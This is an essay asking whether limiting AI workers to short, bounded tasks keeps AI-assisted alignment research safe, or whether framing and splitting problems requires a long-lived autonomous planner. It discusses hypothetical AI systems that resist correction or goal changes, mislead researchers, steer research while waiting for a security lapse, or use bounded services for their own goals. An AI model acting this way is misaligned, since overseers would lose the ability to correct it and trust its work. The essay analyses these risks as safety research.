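# Problem framing and decomposition as the hard core of research, and what this means for short-lived AI workers

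## What are short-lived AI workers meant to achieve, and what is the objection?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to tell when they don't. Few people do this research, and they work at human speed. AI companies already use AI to help build each more capable system. If that work speeds up and alignment research does not, AI may become dangerous before researchers know how to make it safe, so many researchers want AI to do alignment research too. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) named OpenAI's Superalignment team as the most prominent group with this strategy, and thought that teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were probably pursuing something similar.

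But an AI able to do original research in this field could probably also mislead the people who read the research, and they would be relying on it for the work meant to help them decide whether to trust such systems. One proposal for lowering the risk is to limit how much any single AI does. Someone divides the research into small tasks, gives each task to a separate instance, or run, of a model, and shuts the instance down once it returns a result. The same trained model can run thousands of times in parallel, and each instance starts with only its training and whatever text and files its operators supply. An instance that receives one bounded task is a *worker*. The *planner* is the person, AI system or group that decides what to work on, how to split it and what to do with the results.

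### Corrigibility and short lives

People hope to make AI systems corrigible in this way, meaning that the systems accept correction, redirection and shutdown by the people responsible for them. Engineers usually improve a machine by building a flawed version, watching it fail and repairing it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) traces the interest in corrigibility to this habit, because an AI that isn't corrigible generally has an incentive to interfere with the repairs. If engineers change the goal of a system that pursues some outcome, the system will tend to bring about that outcome less often, so preventing the change serves its current goal.

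Researchers disagree about what would make a system corrigible. Gillen describes an early version of corrigibility from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which the AI somehow understands that it may be flawed and so does not resist repair. Paul Christiano's version centres on an AI that seeks the approval of the person in charge. In Max Harms's version, the AI's ultimate goal is to empower that person without manipulating them. These designs all try to shape the AI's motives, whereas a short life changes its circumstances and might help even where shaping its motives has failed.

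Yudkowsky states the idea compactly in a co-written online novel, in a passage that circulates as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The inhabitants of an invented world, dath ilan, draw up rules for building a deliberately limited AI in an emergency. One rule, "myopia", is to break the work into subtasks that each span a limited time, give each stage a compact description of its end state, and use a separate instance for each stage, none of which looks beyond the results of its own. According to the passage, whether this is workable depends on what the builders are trying to do. Fiction is a weak authority for an engineering proposal, but in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* Yudkowsky noted having already written up some of the rules more seriously elsewhere.

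Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, arrived at a related design by asking what AI products look like. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, summarises Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services" as many services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources and that together can outperform people across a wide range of work. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which revisits the model after the arrival of large language models, Drexler observed that communication among models and persistent memory are "strictly optional".

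Ought (2018), a non-profit, developed a still stricter version called factored cognition, a research programme on whether hard thinking can be broken into many small, self-contained subtasks. Ought began with people instead of AI workers. Each person receives one question in an isolated workspace and may answer it, take notes, or pass sub-questions to other people, who work under the same rules. A workspace might last 15 minutes. Nobody sees more than a fragment of the tree of questions, and the time limit is meant to prevent anyone from building up unwritten knowledge of the project.

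Short-lived AI workers are meant to be easier to correct, partly because they have little time. Barnett and Gillen worry about an AI that delays, steers the research and waits for a lapse in security, and an instance that ends within the hour has little opportunity to wait. It also carries no memory into the next task, so whatever it worked out about its supervisors is lost unless it wrote it down. Its output, such as a table or a hundred lines of code, is small enough for a person to read before anyone acts on it. Limits on resources are also part of the case. Drexler contrasts open-ended goals, which may motivate secret plans to gain power, with bounded tasks that have limits on time and budget.

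### Three meanings of "long-lived"

Calling an AI "long-lived" can mean that it runs for a long time, has persistent memory, or has long-term goals. An AI can have some of these without the others, but people tend to conflate them because a human researcher has all three.

An AI can work on a long project without having a long-term goal. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of the following year. This person asks an AI for a plan, then for each next step as events unfold, and rewards each suggestion as it comes. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for its current suggestion, even though the project lasts a year or more.

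Persistent memory means notes, files or logs that outlive the instances that write them and that later instances read. It does not require long runs. Barnett and Gillen describe a research assistant that works in stretches equivalent to four hours of human labour. If it keeps what it has learned from one stretch to the next, it accumulates skills and can follow a plan across dozens of runs, even though each run is short.

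A long-term goal concerns outcomes well after the current task, and it can be present even in an exchange that takes a minute and leaves no trace. In Carlsmith's example, a company has trained a model to be harmless. When a user asks for help building a bomb, the company wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

Shutting down an instance after its task limits only how long it runs. To limit memory, operators must also control what the instance leaves behind. Goals come mostly from training, which all instances of a model share, so the next instance will have any long-term goal that training produced.

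### The acts of research

The objection to short-lived workers applies much more to some research activities than to others. A small imaginary study in machine learning will show the difference.

Suppose a research group suspects that its chatbot flatters people. *Choosing a question* means deciding to spend a month on this rather than on whether the chatbot leaks private data. *Framing* means deciding how to represent the problem and what would count as an answer. Flattery could mean praising bad essays, echoing a user's politics, or dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. The group settles on dropped answers because it can count them. It will ask the chatbot factual questions, have the user object to each correct answer, and record how often the chatbot drops the answer.

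The next step is *splitting*, or decomposition, which means dividing the framed problem into subtasks whose results fit back together. For example, one worker collects 500 questions with known answers, and another writes the objections, some polite and some rude. A third runs the test on versions of the model from before and after the last stage of training, and a fourth computes the rates. Carrying out these subtasks is *execution*.

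Suppose the model gave in 20 percent of the time before the last stage of training and 40 percent afterwards. *Integration* means combining the workers' results and using them to revise the framing or the split. At this stage, the group notices that the increase might not be flattery, because a model that had only become readier to rethink its answers might also drop more of the correct ones by mistake. To tell the difference, the group has to object to the model's *wrong* answers as well. A model that rethinks will give in mostly when it was wrong, whereas a flatterer will give in about as often either way. So the group changes its definition of flattery and orders a second set of conversations. The worker that computed the rates did so correctly, and nothing in its task gave it a reason to think about wrong answers.

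Under the proposal, the workers carry out tasks, while a planner chooses and frames the problem, splits it up and integrates the results. Those who proposed short-lived workers mostly assumed that the planner would be human. In Drexler's scheme, AI systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans, but *Role Architectures* describes choice as "a human function", with AI helping to evaluate and explain the options. Under the rules in Yudkowsky's novel, the human operators also take over any vital thinking they can do without slowing the AI so much that it becomes useless.

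### The objection

The objection is that people will not be able to keep that role, and that whatever takes it over will bring back the danger that the short lives were supposed to remove. In steps:

1. Most of the difficulty of research lies in choosing questions, framing them and splitting them.
2. That work does not itself divide into pieces that short-lived instances could do.
3. Whoever does it needs the autonomy that makes an AI dangerous.
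4. People cannot do it well enough themselves, and cannot check it well enough when an AI does it.

If all four premises hold, a laboratory that wants good research will end up with a long-lived, autonomous AI as its planner, and using short-lived workers will add little safety.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without premise 1, a modest planner would be enough, because the workers would do the hard thinking. Without premise 2, a laboratory could replace the planner with more short-lived instances, such as one to suggest questions and another to criticise the proposed split. Without premise 3, there would be a long-lived planner but no special reason to fear it. Without premise 4, a person could do the planning, or at least catch a bad plan before the workers carried it out. The premises are also matters of degree ("most", "well enough"), so a good part of the conclusion may still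 hold if a critic only weakens one of them.

Premise 3 depends on the sense in which a planner must be long-lived. It has to keep track of the project, either in its own memory or in files. People disagree about whether it must also have a long-term goal, and Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment work could be done without one.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Its claims come from different authors who made them for different purposes, some while defending the practice of splitting work up. Ought, for instance, conceded something close to premise 1 for one kind of task. When participants must work out what a sentence means without relying on their own feel for the language, finding the right way to split the task is substantially harder than the task itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued the general case against splitting problems, which bears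 on premise 2. The source for premise 3 is a remark in the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, which another participant read as Yudkowsky positing a kind of conservation law. On this view, whether a system is far-seeing depends on the problem it solves, not on its parts, so a crowd of short-sighted workers that together produced a far-reaching plan would still be a far-seeing system.

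Barnett and Gillen come closest to stating the whole objection, in an appendix about their four-hour research assistant. They suppose that the assistant must speed up alignment research thirtyfold. A human researcher who works 12 hours a day must then get through the equivalent of 360 hours of work daily, which is 90 four-hour tasks, or one every eight minutes. In those eight minutes, the researcher has to understand the last result, judge it and decide what to do next.

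The objection also includes a dilemma about memory. If the operators wipe the assistant's memory after each task, it spends all of the next one catching up, much as a newcomer to the Manhattan Project could not have caught up and contributed anything in four hours. If they let it remember, it can plan across tasks and is no longer a four-hour assistant in any sense that matters for safety. Some work is also hard to divide because nobody can judge the pieces. On a mathematical proof that would take a person 12 hours, the assistant might make some progress in its first four hours, but the human could not tell whether it was really working on the proof.

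This covers premises 2 and 4 fairly directly and a good part of premise 3. Premise 1 appears only in a footnote, which lists "inventing conceptual frames for specific problems" among the skills that today's safe and useful AIs lack. The human in the appendix is still nominally the planner, though the assistant's listed jobs include coming up with good research tasks for other AIs.

Ngo's comments on Drexler describe the separate AI planner that Barnett and Gillen say little about. Ngo argues that many complex tasks are hard to divide. Writing the comments, for example, required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly updating it, and Ngo could not see how several services would share that work. Even if every service were safely bounded, something would have to combine them for each new task. This "overseer" would need a broad understanding of the world and,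 probably, training episodes of arbitrary length, so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also had its own goals, it could use the bounded services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, Ngo thought, their real disagreement was over how well such an overseer could compete with one that was not built from bounded services.

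## Why might framing and splitting a problem be harder than solving the parts?

According to Premise 1, most of the difficulty of research lies in deciding what the problem is and how to divide it. Simple arithmetic partly supports this, because a good split can make a problem millions of times smaller, and good splits can be rare.

Suppose a designer has to make six choices with ten options each, and only one combination works. If the designer can test each choice separately, ten trials per choice, or 60 in all, are enough. If a test shows only whether the whole combination works, the designer may have to try all 1,000,000 combinations. In general, *n* choices with *k* options each take about *n* × *k* trials when they can be tested separately and *k* to the power *n* when they can only be tested together. A seventh choice would add ten trials if the designer can test it separately and nine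 million if not.

A forum post, *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, argues that after a good split, the degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. It adds that which choices can vary independently depends on the problem, so a planner has to discover where the problem can be split rather than choose.

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), which later became a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 will do. Each dial has its own correct setting in both safes, but the clicks let the burglar find them one at a time. Splitting research similarly depends on being able to tell whether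 a part is right before the whole is finished. Barnett and Gillen's 12-hour proof doesn't allow this, because nobody can judge it after four hours.

Simon's essay also compares two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever the telephone rings. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens, so an interruption costs only a few minutes' work. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch on average and Hora fewer than 1,200, a ratio of about 2,000. (Simon's own figure was 4,000. A reading guide from MIT credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation was faulty.)

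Short-lived AI workers are interrupted by design, so they can only build watches the way Hora does. But the comparison starts after Hora has designed a watch made of stable groups of ten parts, so it leaves out the effort of designing it, which is the subject of premise 1.

### What it takes to find a good split

Three parts can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. The number of possible groupings, called a Bell number, is 115,975 for ten parts and about 52 trillion for twenty.

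Most of these groupings are useless if the parts depend on one another. Suppose ten parts form three clusters, of four, three and three parts, and everything within a cluster affects everything else in it. Only five of the 115,975 groupings keep every cluster whole and so avoid separating parts that depend on each other. One of those five puts all ten parts in a single group, which doesn't split the problem. The best grouping gives each cluster its own group. With ten options for each part, it leaves 12,000 combinations to try instead of ten billion.

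The search for a split is usually easier than these numbers make it look, because nobody goes through the groupings one by one. Ten parts form only 45 pairs, so a planner who could test each pair for a dependency could find the clusters with 45 tests. The search becomes hard when the dependencies are difficult to detect, perhaps because each test takes months or because two parts clash only in the presence of a third.

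The planner may also have listed the wrong parts. In the flattery study, regrouping the four subtasks would not have added an instruction for the group to object to wrong answers as well.

Even after a good split, the parts usually still affect each other. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions within its subsystems are stronger than those between them, according to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of his essay. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently. In Simon's example of heat in a building, neighbouring corners of a room reach the same temperature within hours, while heat takes days to even out between rooms with well-insulated walls. Someone studying a room can therefore ignore the rest of the building for an hour, but not for a week.

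Research projects probably behave similarly. A worker with an hour-long task can treat the other tasks as fixed with little harm. Over a year, however, the effects of weak connections between tasks add up. For example, a definition that one worker chose for convenience can rule out an experiment that another proposed. Workers that last an hour never see these slow effects, so whoever integrates their results has to notice them.

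John Wentworth has proposed, along the same lines, that each subproblem should involve only a few components of the system, and ideally just one. A complete list of everything that must go right can fail this test, because every item may involve the whole system. For example, if an AI has to be both capable and honest, and both properties depend on the same training data, a team working on one will keep disturbing the results of a team working on the other.

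Another researcher replied that a split can be useful even if the pieces never fit together. Before inventing logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, Scott Garrabrant designed systems that each had one or a few of the desired properties. No part of the final method corresponds to these earlier systems, but they helped because Garrabrant learned from building them. A planner who received only the finished systems from a series of workers might have learned much less.

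### The mutilated chessboard

The arithmetic of splitting a problem starts from a list of parts already chosen. A classic puzzle shows how much can depend on how someone describes a problem before dividing it.

Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a 64-square chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have the same total area as the remaining board. Can they cover it exactly?

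The obvious approach is to start laying dominoes. There are many arrangements to try, since an intact board has 12,988,816 coverings. On the cut board, a careful solver places 30 dominoes and is left with two squares that do not touch. This looks like a near miss, so the solver rearranges a few dominoes and tries again.

Splitting the board among several workers does not help much. If four workers each get a quarter, two of the quarters are missing a corner and have 15 squares. The workers with those quarters correctly report that dominoes cannot cover an odd number of squares. But a domino may lie across the line between two quarters, so these reports don't show whether dominoes can cover the whole board. A domino could cross in 16 places, and the planner would have to work through the possible patterns of crossings to combine the answers.

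When the squares are coloured black and white as on a chessboard, diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Every domino covers one black and one white square wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, which makes the covering impossible. Someone who would never have thought of colouring the squares can check this argument in a minute.

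A computer can finish the search on a board of ordinary size, though a person working by hand cannot. On larger boards, the search can be infeasible even for a computer, depending on its method of reasoning. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that in resolution, a simple form of step-by-step logic used by many automatic provers, the shortest proof grows exponentially with the width of the board. The argument from colours stays the same length for every board with an even number of squares on each side.

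In a study published in 1990, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon watched people attempt the puzzle. Some participants had a blank grid, some had a coloured one, and others had squares labelled with alternating words, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People typically began by trying to cover the board and kept trying long after it had stopped being productive. Those with "bread" and "butter" solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with a blank grid, and needed fewer hints. The unusual words probably made it easier to notice that the squares came in pairs.

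Kaplan and Simon thought that successful solvers searched for a new representation much as they had searched for a covering. It helped to look for whatever stayed the same in every failed attempt, such as the colour of the two leftover squares. *What makes an insight problem?*, a paper on the psychology of problem solving, argues that information-processing theories have generally failed to explain insight, but treats Kaplan and Simon's account as an exception. If Kaplan and Simon were right, finding a frame is a search with clues, which may be hard but is something a machine could do.

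How hard a problem is to frame depends on what the solver already knows. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts did better on the mutilated checkerboard problem but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. The solution depends on the colours of the squares, which chess players think about all the time because a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. Language models are trained on text describing far more tricks of this kind than any chess player has read about, which should make many framings easy for them to find. This helps less when a problem needs a concept that nobody has written down.

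### What happens to proofs without lemmas

Mathematicians split proofs using lemmas, intermediate results that they prove once and then cite wherever they need them. Logicians can measure unusually exactly how much lemmas help by comparing the lengths of proofs with and without them.

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that proofs in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can always be rewritten without lemmas. The mechanical procedure for doing this repeats a lemma's derivation wherever the proof uses it. It is called *cut elimination*, after the cut rule, which allows a proof to use a lemma. The resulting proof can be much longer. If a proof has 20 lemmas and each uses the one before it twice, the expanded proof contains the derivation of the first more than half a million times. With lemmas about all objects of some kind, the expansion can outgrow any fixed tower of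 exponentials. In his 1984 paper "Don't Eliminate Cut", the logician George Boolos drew the practical conclusion that proofs should keep their lemmas.

In 1987 Boolos published a related example, this time about the language used to write a proof. His example is an argument with five premises. Three define a function that grows extraordinarily fast. The other two state that some property holds of the first number, and that if it holds of any number, it also holds of the next. The conclusion is that the property holds of one particular value of the function.

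A person sees at once that this must be true, because the property holds for every number that can be reached by counting. First-order logic cannot express that thought directly, so the proof in effect has to work up towards an enormous number. Ketland (2022) explains in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* that the shortest first-order derivation is astronomically long, whereas one in second-order logic, which can also talk about sets of numbers, fits on a page or two. In a message about the project, Ketland put the size of the first-order derivation at an exponential stack of 2s at least 65,536 high. A stack of four 2s, or 2^(2^(2^2)), is already 65,536, and a stack of five has 19,729 digits.

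The short proof depends on a definition of the set of numbers that belong to every collection containing the first number and, for each number in it, the next one. The proof then shows that the function never leads out of that set. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, found that software could complete the proof automatically once people had supplied one or two suitable definitions, which took only a couple of lines. Without them, the software would have had to produce a proof too long for any computer to write out.

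Boolos's example is not an isolated case. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that moving to a more expressive system of arithmetic can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function of their new length, a result that Ketland also discusses. So there is no general limit to how much a better representation can shorten a proof.

This is strong evidence that a good frame can be valuable, but weaker evidence that it is hard to find. Logicians build these examples to be extreme, and most proofs would not grow nearly as long without their lemmas. A valuable definition can also be easy to find. Some are obvious to a person who has seen a few similar problems, and AI systems already propose lemmas of their own. Premise 1 requires frames that are both valuable and hard to find, and the chessboard is better evidence of this than the examples from logic.

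### When the split is routine and the labour is enormous

Factoring a large number is nearly the opposite of the chessboard puzzle. The widely used encryption scheme RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. For numbers as large as those in recent factoring records, everyone uses the same method, the number field sieve.

The underlying idea works on small numbers too. The number 91 is 100 − 9, the difference between the squares of 10 and 3, so it equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a very large number, the sieve looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of it. To make them, it collects billions of "relations", each of which describes numbers that break down into small primes, and then combines relations until every prime appears an even number of times. Each machine can search for relations independently, so the work is easy to distribute.

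In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), searching for relations took 2,450 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), and combining them took another 250 core-years. Tens of thousands of machines shared the work.

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the next number in the series, RSA-260, on September 3, 2026. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, kjfriedo reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz. The search for relations took 3,813 GPU-days and produced 13.85 billion of them, and combining them took another 467. AI coding agents helped adapt existing software to graphics chips and tune it. The method was not new, but Lu estimated that the search used about a tenth of the resources that the best publicly known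 software would have needed.

Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number, with existing factoring software he had adapted using Claude. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes the result to the coordination of computing capacity rather than a new algorithm.

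Short-lived workers would do very well here. The planner's job is mostly bookkeeping, and even outsiders can predict how much computation the work will take. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation with the methods of the time. Researchers can rarely make that kind of estimate when they still have to find the right approach.

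The sieve still includes something like framing. Before the search starts, the software has to choose the polynomials that determine which numbers it will examine, and a good choice makes relations much more common. Choosing the polynomials took 643 of Lu's GPU-days, about 13 percent of the total. Although this is a choice of representation, it needs no insight during the run, because a program can generate candidates and score them. When frames can be scored automatically, finding a good one can become another large computation.

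A defender of premise 1 can reply that the hard thinking happened decades ago, when mathematicians invented the sieve, and that running it again is hardly research. That is mostly fair, although Lu's tenfold saving took real engineering skill. Labour alone also becomes insufficient as the numbers grow. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that the 2,048-bit numbers in common use would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 with the same method. At Weis's rate, that is roughly a trillion GPU-years.

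Going much further would take better ideas, and AI is beginning to supply some of these too. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Aaronson explained in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that an AI had also found a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which underlie some newer encryption schemes. Rumours had wrongly described this result as a major breakthrough in factoring. So it would be a mistake to assume that AI will supply only the labour and that all the new methods will come from people.

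### Three versions of the claim

The chessboard and the sieve are real examples, so premise 1 cannot be true of every problem, though it might still be true of most research. People who say that framing is the hard part can mean at least three things, and different evidence would count against each.

People who call framing the harder part may mean that it takes most of the time. Records of how researchers spend their hours could refute this, provided that someone chose the projects in advance and not to suit the argument. AI complicates the test because faster execution raises the share of time spent on framing. Suppose a project takes 20 hours of framing and 80 of execution. If AI workers do the execution 20 times faster, it takes four hours, and framing goes from a fifth of the total to five-sixths without becoming any harder.

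A different claim is that ability matters most in framing, so a weak planner hurts a project more than weak workers do, even if planning takes only an afternoon. One could test this by varying the planner's ability while keeping the workers the same, then varying the workers' ability while keeping the planner the same. If a weak planner with excellent workers did about as well as an excellent planner with weak workers, that would be evidence against the claim.

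The boldest claim is that some framing will always be hard, however good AI becomes, because each framing that becomes routine opens up new problems that need framing. This is difficult to refute because a believer can always say that whatever AI has just managed was never the hard kind. To make the claim testable, believers would have to name the hard framing tasks in advance. The claim would then be weakened if systems without a long-lived planner did those tasks in one new field after another.

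The objection to short-lived workers depends mainly on the claim that framing takes exceptional skill. If framing were slow but took little skill, a laboratory could use a less capable planner and accept some delay. But if it does take exceptional skill, the laboratory needs an exceptional planner, however little time the framing takes. Whether framing always stays hard affects how long the problem would last, but a laboratory that needs help with alignment research for only a few years may not have to settle that question.

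All three claims become empty if every difficulty counts as framing. When a worker makes an arithmetic mistake, someone can always say that the planner should have framed the task to prevent it. One way to avoid this is to write the task down before work begins. The difficulty was in execution if a more capable worker would have succeeded with the same instructions, and in framing if even the best worker would have returned a correct but useless result. By this test, the missing questions in the flattery study were a failure of framing.

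The chessboard problem is different because the instruction "cover this board with 31 dominoes, or prove that nobody can" is adequate, and a capable worker could think of using the squares' colours within a single short task. It could change the representation of the problem without a long life, a memory of earlier tasks or any view of the wider project. Premise 1 can therefore be true of such problems while premise 2 is false. The objection applies only where the right frame depends on more information than a single worker can take in or learn before its task ends.

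## What does the study of human researchers show?

The chessboard puzzle and factoring are extreme cases, the first nearly all framing and the second nearly all labour. Premise 1 is about research as a whole, so it is natural to test it by studying researchers.

### What scientists say

Scientists who write about their own work often consider the question more important than the answer. In *The Evolution of Physics*, a popular history from 1938, Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution", which may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Psychologists of creativity like this passage. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) quotes it to support the idea that great achievements answer questions nobody had yet asked.

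Einstein's own career fits this only partly. In 1907 he had the thought that led to general relativity, that a person in free fall feels no gravity, but he didn't reach the final equations until late 1915. He spent some of those eight years reframing the problem, above all by deciding to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time. But one setback looks more like a failure of execution. In 1912 he wrote down something very close to the right equations and rejected them, apparently because he mistakenly believed they disagreed with Newton's theory where gravity is weak.

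In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled asking chemists at Bell Labs over lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out problems like time travel. The biologist Uri Alon turned this kind of advice into a procedure in a 2009 essay, "How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem". Alon compares problems by how feasible they are and how much they would add to knowledge, and he tells new lab members not to commit to one for three months, which is still a small part of a doctorate.

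All of this evidence is testimony from people whose choices turned out well. People rarely collect advice from scientists who chose equally good problems but got stuck in the calculations. Hamming was also speaking to professional researchers, who had all shown that they could do technical work. Technical ability varies less in such a group, so taste in problems will look like what matters, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. The workers in a laboratory with thousands of capable AIs would also all be able to do technical work, so the testimony may describe that laboratory better than it describes science in general.

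### Watching art students choose what to draw

Psychologists began to measure "problem finding" in the 1960s, starting with artists, whose choices are easy to watch. Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels asked 31 male third- and fourth-year students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to make a still-life drawing. Each had an hour and could choose from 27 objects, including grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism. Sawyer recounts in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that about half quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the rest of the time refining the drawing. The others kept handling and rearranging objects, erasing and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

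A panel of experts then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more while setting up their drawings produced work that the panel rated as more original but not better crafted. This supports the idea that framing and execution are separate abilities.

The study had only 31 students, though. Abdulla's *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* (2016) lists four correlations from it, ranging from 0.13 to 0.54. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.) With so few students, the two lowest could easily be chance, and the highest is compatible with a true value from 0.23 to 0.75. Thomas Bouchard and Gail Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and got conflicting results, with correlations from −0.45 to 0.65.

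Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi published a book on the project, *The Creative Vision*, in 1976. They traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Those who had explored most were the more successful artists, while eight of the 11 who had explored least had given up art, according to Sawyer. However, the students who explored more may have cared more about art, and that alone could have kept them in the profession.

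Success also depended on many things besides finding problems. Freeman (1994), in *The Artists Project*, mentions being gregarious and able to withstand the pressures of the art world. Eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students in the wider project were selling real estate or renovating houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. The women had outscored the men on creativity tests and teachers' ratings of promise, but none was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that one cannot explain creative success by studying individuals alone.

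Csikszentmihalyi also used the distinction between finding and solving problems in a dispute with Herbert Simon. Simon had written a program that, given the right data, could reproduce famous discoveries in physics and chemistry within minutes, and he concluded that creativity was only fast problem-solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that someone had to choose the right data, and that Simon had done this for the program. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose records of planetary positions made Kepler's laws possible, had to decide for himself which data to collect.

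The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that choosing the data was the harder part. Brahe's decision to measure planetary positions more precisely than anyone before was framing, but carrying it out took more than 20 years of observations.

### From creativity to difficulty

Larger samples show a weaker link between problem finding and creativity. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018; in print 2020) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants. Abdulla's thesis, based on the same number of studies and participants, reports an average correlation of 0.22 between the two, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the average corresponds to about 5 percent. For tasks in science and mathematics, the correlation was 0.16, or less than 3 percent of variation.

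These correlations are low, but not unusually low for creativity research. An earlier analysis put the correlation between creativity and IQ at 0.17. They are also rough, because the studies disagree far more than chance would explain and the average doesn't represent a typical study. One study of 2,636 people reported a correlation of 0.99, which is hardly believable for two separate psychological measures. Dropping it lowers the average to 0.20. A statistical check also suggested that small studies with strong results were overrepresented. More than a third of the 196 correlations came from schoolchildren, who differ greatly from research scientists.

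Even a strong correlation would not show that finding problems is the hard part. If cooks who taste their food before serving it made much better meals than cooks who don't, tasting would predict quality well, even though anyone can do it. A difficult and essential skill may also predict nothing if everyone in the sample has it. The art students had all lasted at least three years at a highly competitive school, so differences in basic drawing skill could have had little effect.

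To measure difficulty, experimenters would need to give one student's arrangement of objects to another. They could take an arrangement from a student who explored a lot and give it to one who explored very little. If the second student's drawing improved greatly, choosing the arrangement had been the obstacle. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi didn't try this.

The correlation of 0.16 should slightly lower confidence in premise 1. If framing ability accounted for most of the difference between good and bad scientific work, we would expect a much higher correlation. But poor measurement lowers correlations, and a short test of hypothesis-writing may capture little of what Einstein meant by formulating a problem.

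### Who does the thinking in a team

Many journals now require authors to state what each of them did. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used such statements from 89,575 papers in four journals to see which activities the same person tends to do. One group of activities, which they counted as leading work, consisted of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. Everything else, from collecting data to commenting on drafts, counted as support. The share of a team's members who did any leading work, which they called the "L ratio", averaged about 0.4.

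Most older papers have no such statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the ratio from other information, such as the authors' career age and publication record. The estimates correlated at 0.66 with the real values, and the team used the model to extend the analysis to 16.4 million papers. Papers from teams with a higher ratio were more likely to be among the 10 percent that combined topics in the most unusual ways. They also had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after 20 years. The pattern held when the same person moved between teams of the same size.

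This is some evidence that conceptual work matters for novelty, but the causes remain unclear, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A project on an unfamiliar topic may give more people a chance to lead, while one on a well-understood topic mainly needs people to carry out the work. Novelty in this sense also doesn't measure quality or difficulty, since a paper can be the first to combine certain topics because combining them is pointless.

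The study complicates both sides of the argument about short-lived workers. A team of one planner and four workers who only carry out instructions would have an L ratio of 0.2, half the average, and on this evidence would probably produce less novel work. However, the objection assumes that conceptual work must be concentrated in a single planner, whereas the more novel teams spread it among more people. Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou similarly argue, in a preprint described in the blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), that disruptive work depends more on how a collaboration is organised than on its size.

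None of this evidence shows how long the conceptual work takes. For the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers about their working days in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these were quick compared with writing and debugging code. Engineering remained a core part of the job even for those who had taken on more planning as they became more senior. This counts against the version of premise 1 in which framing takes most of the time, at least for machine learning in 2024, but is compatible with the version in which framing demands the most ability.

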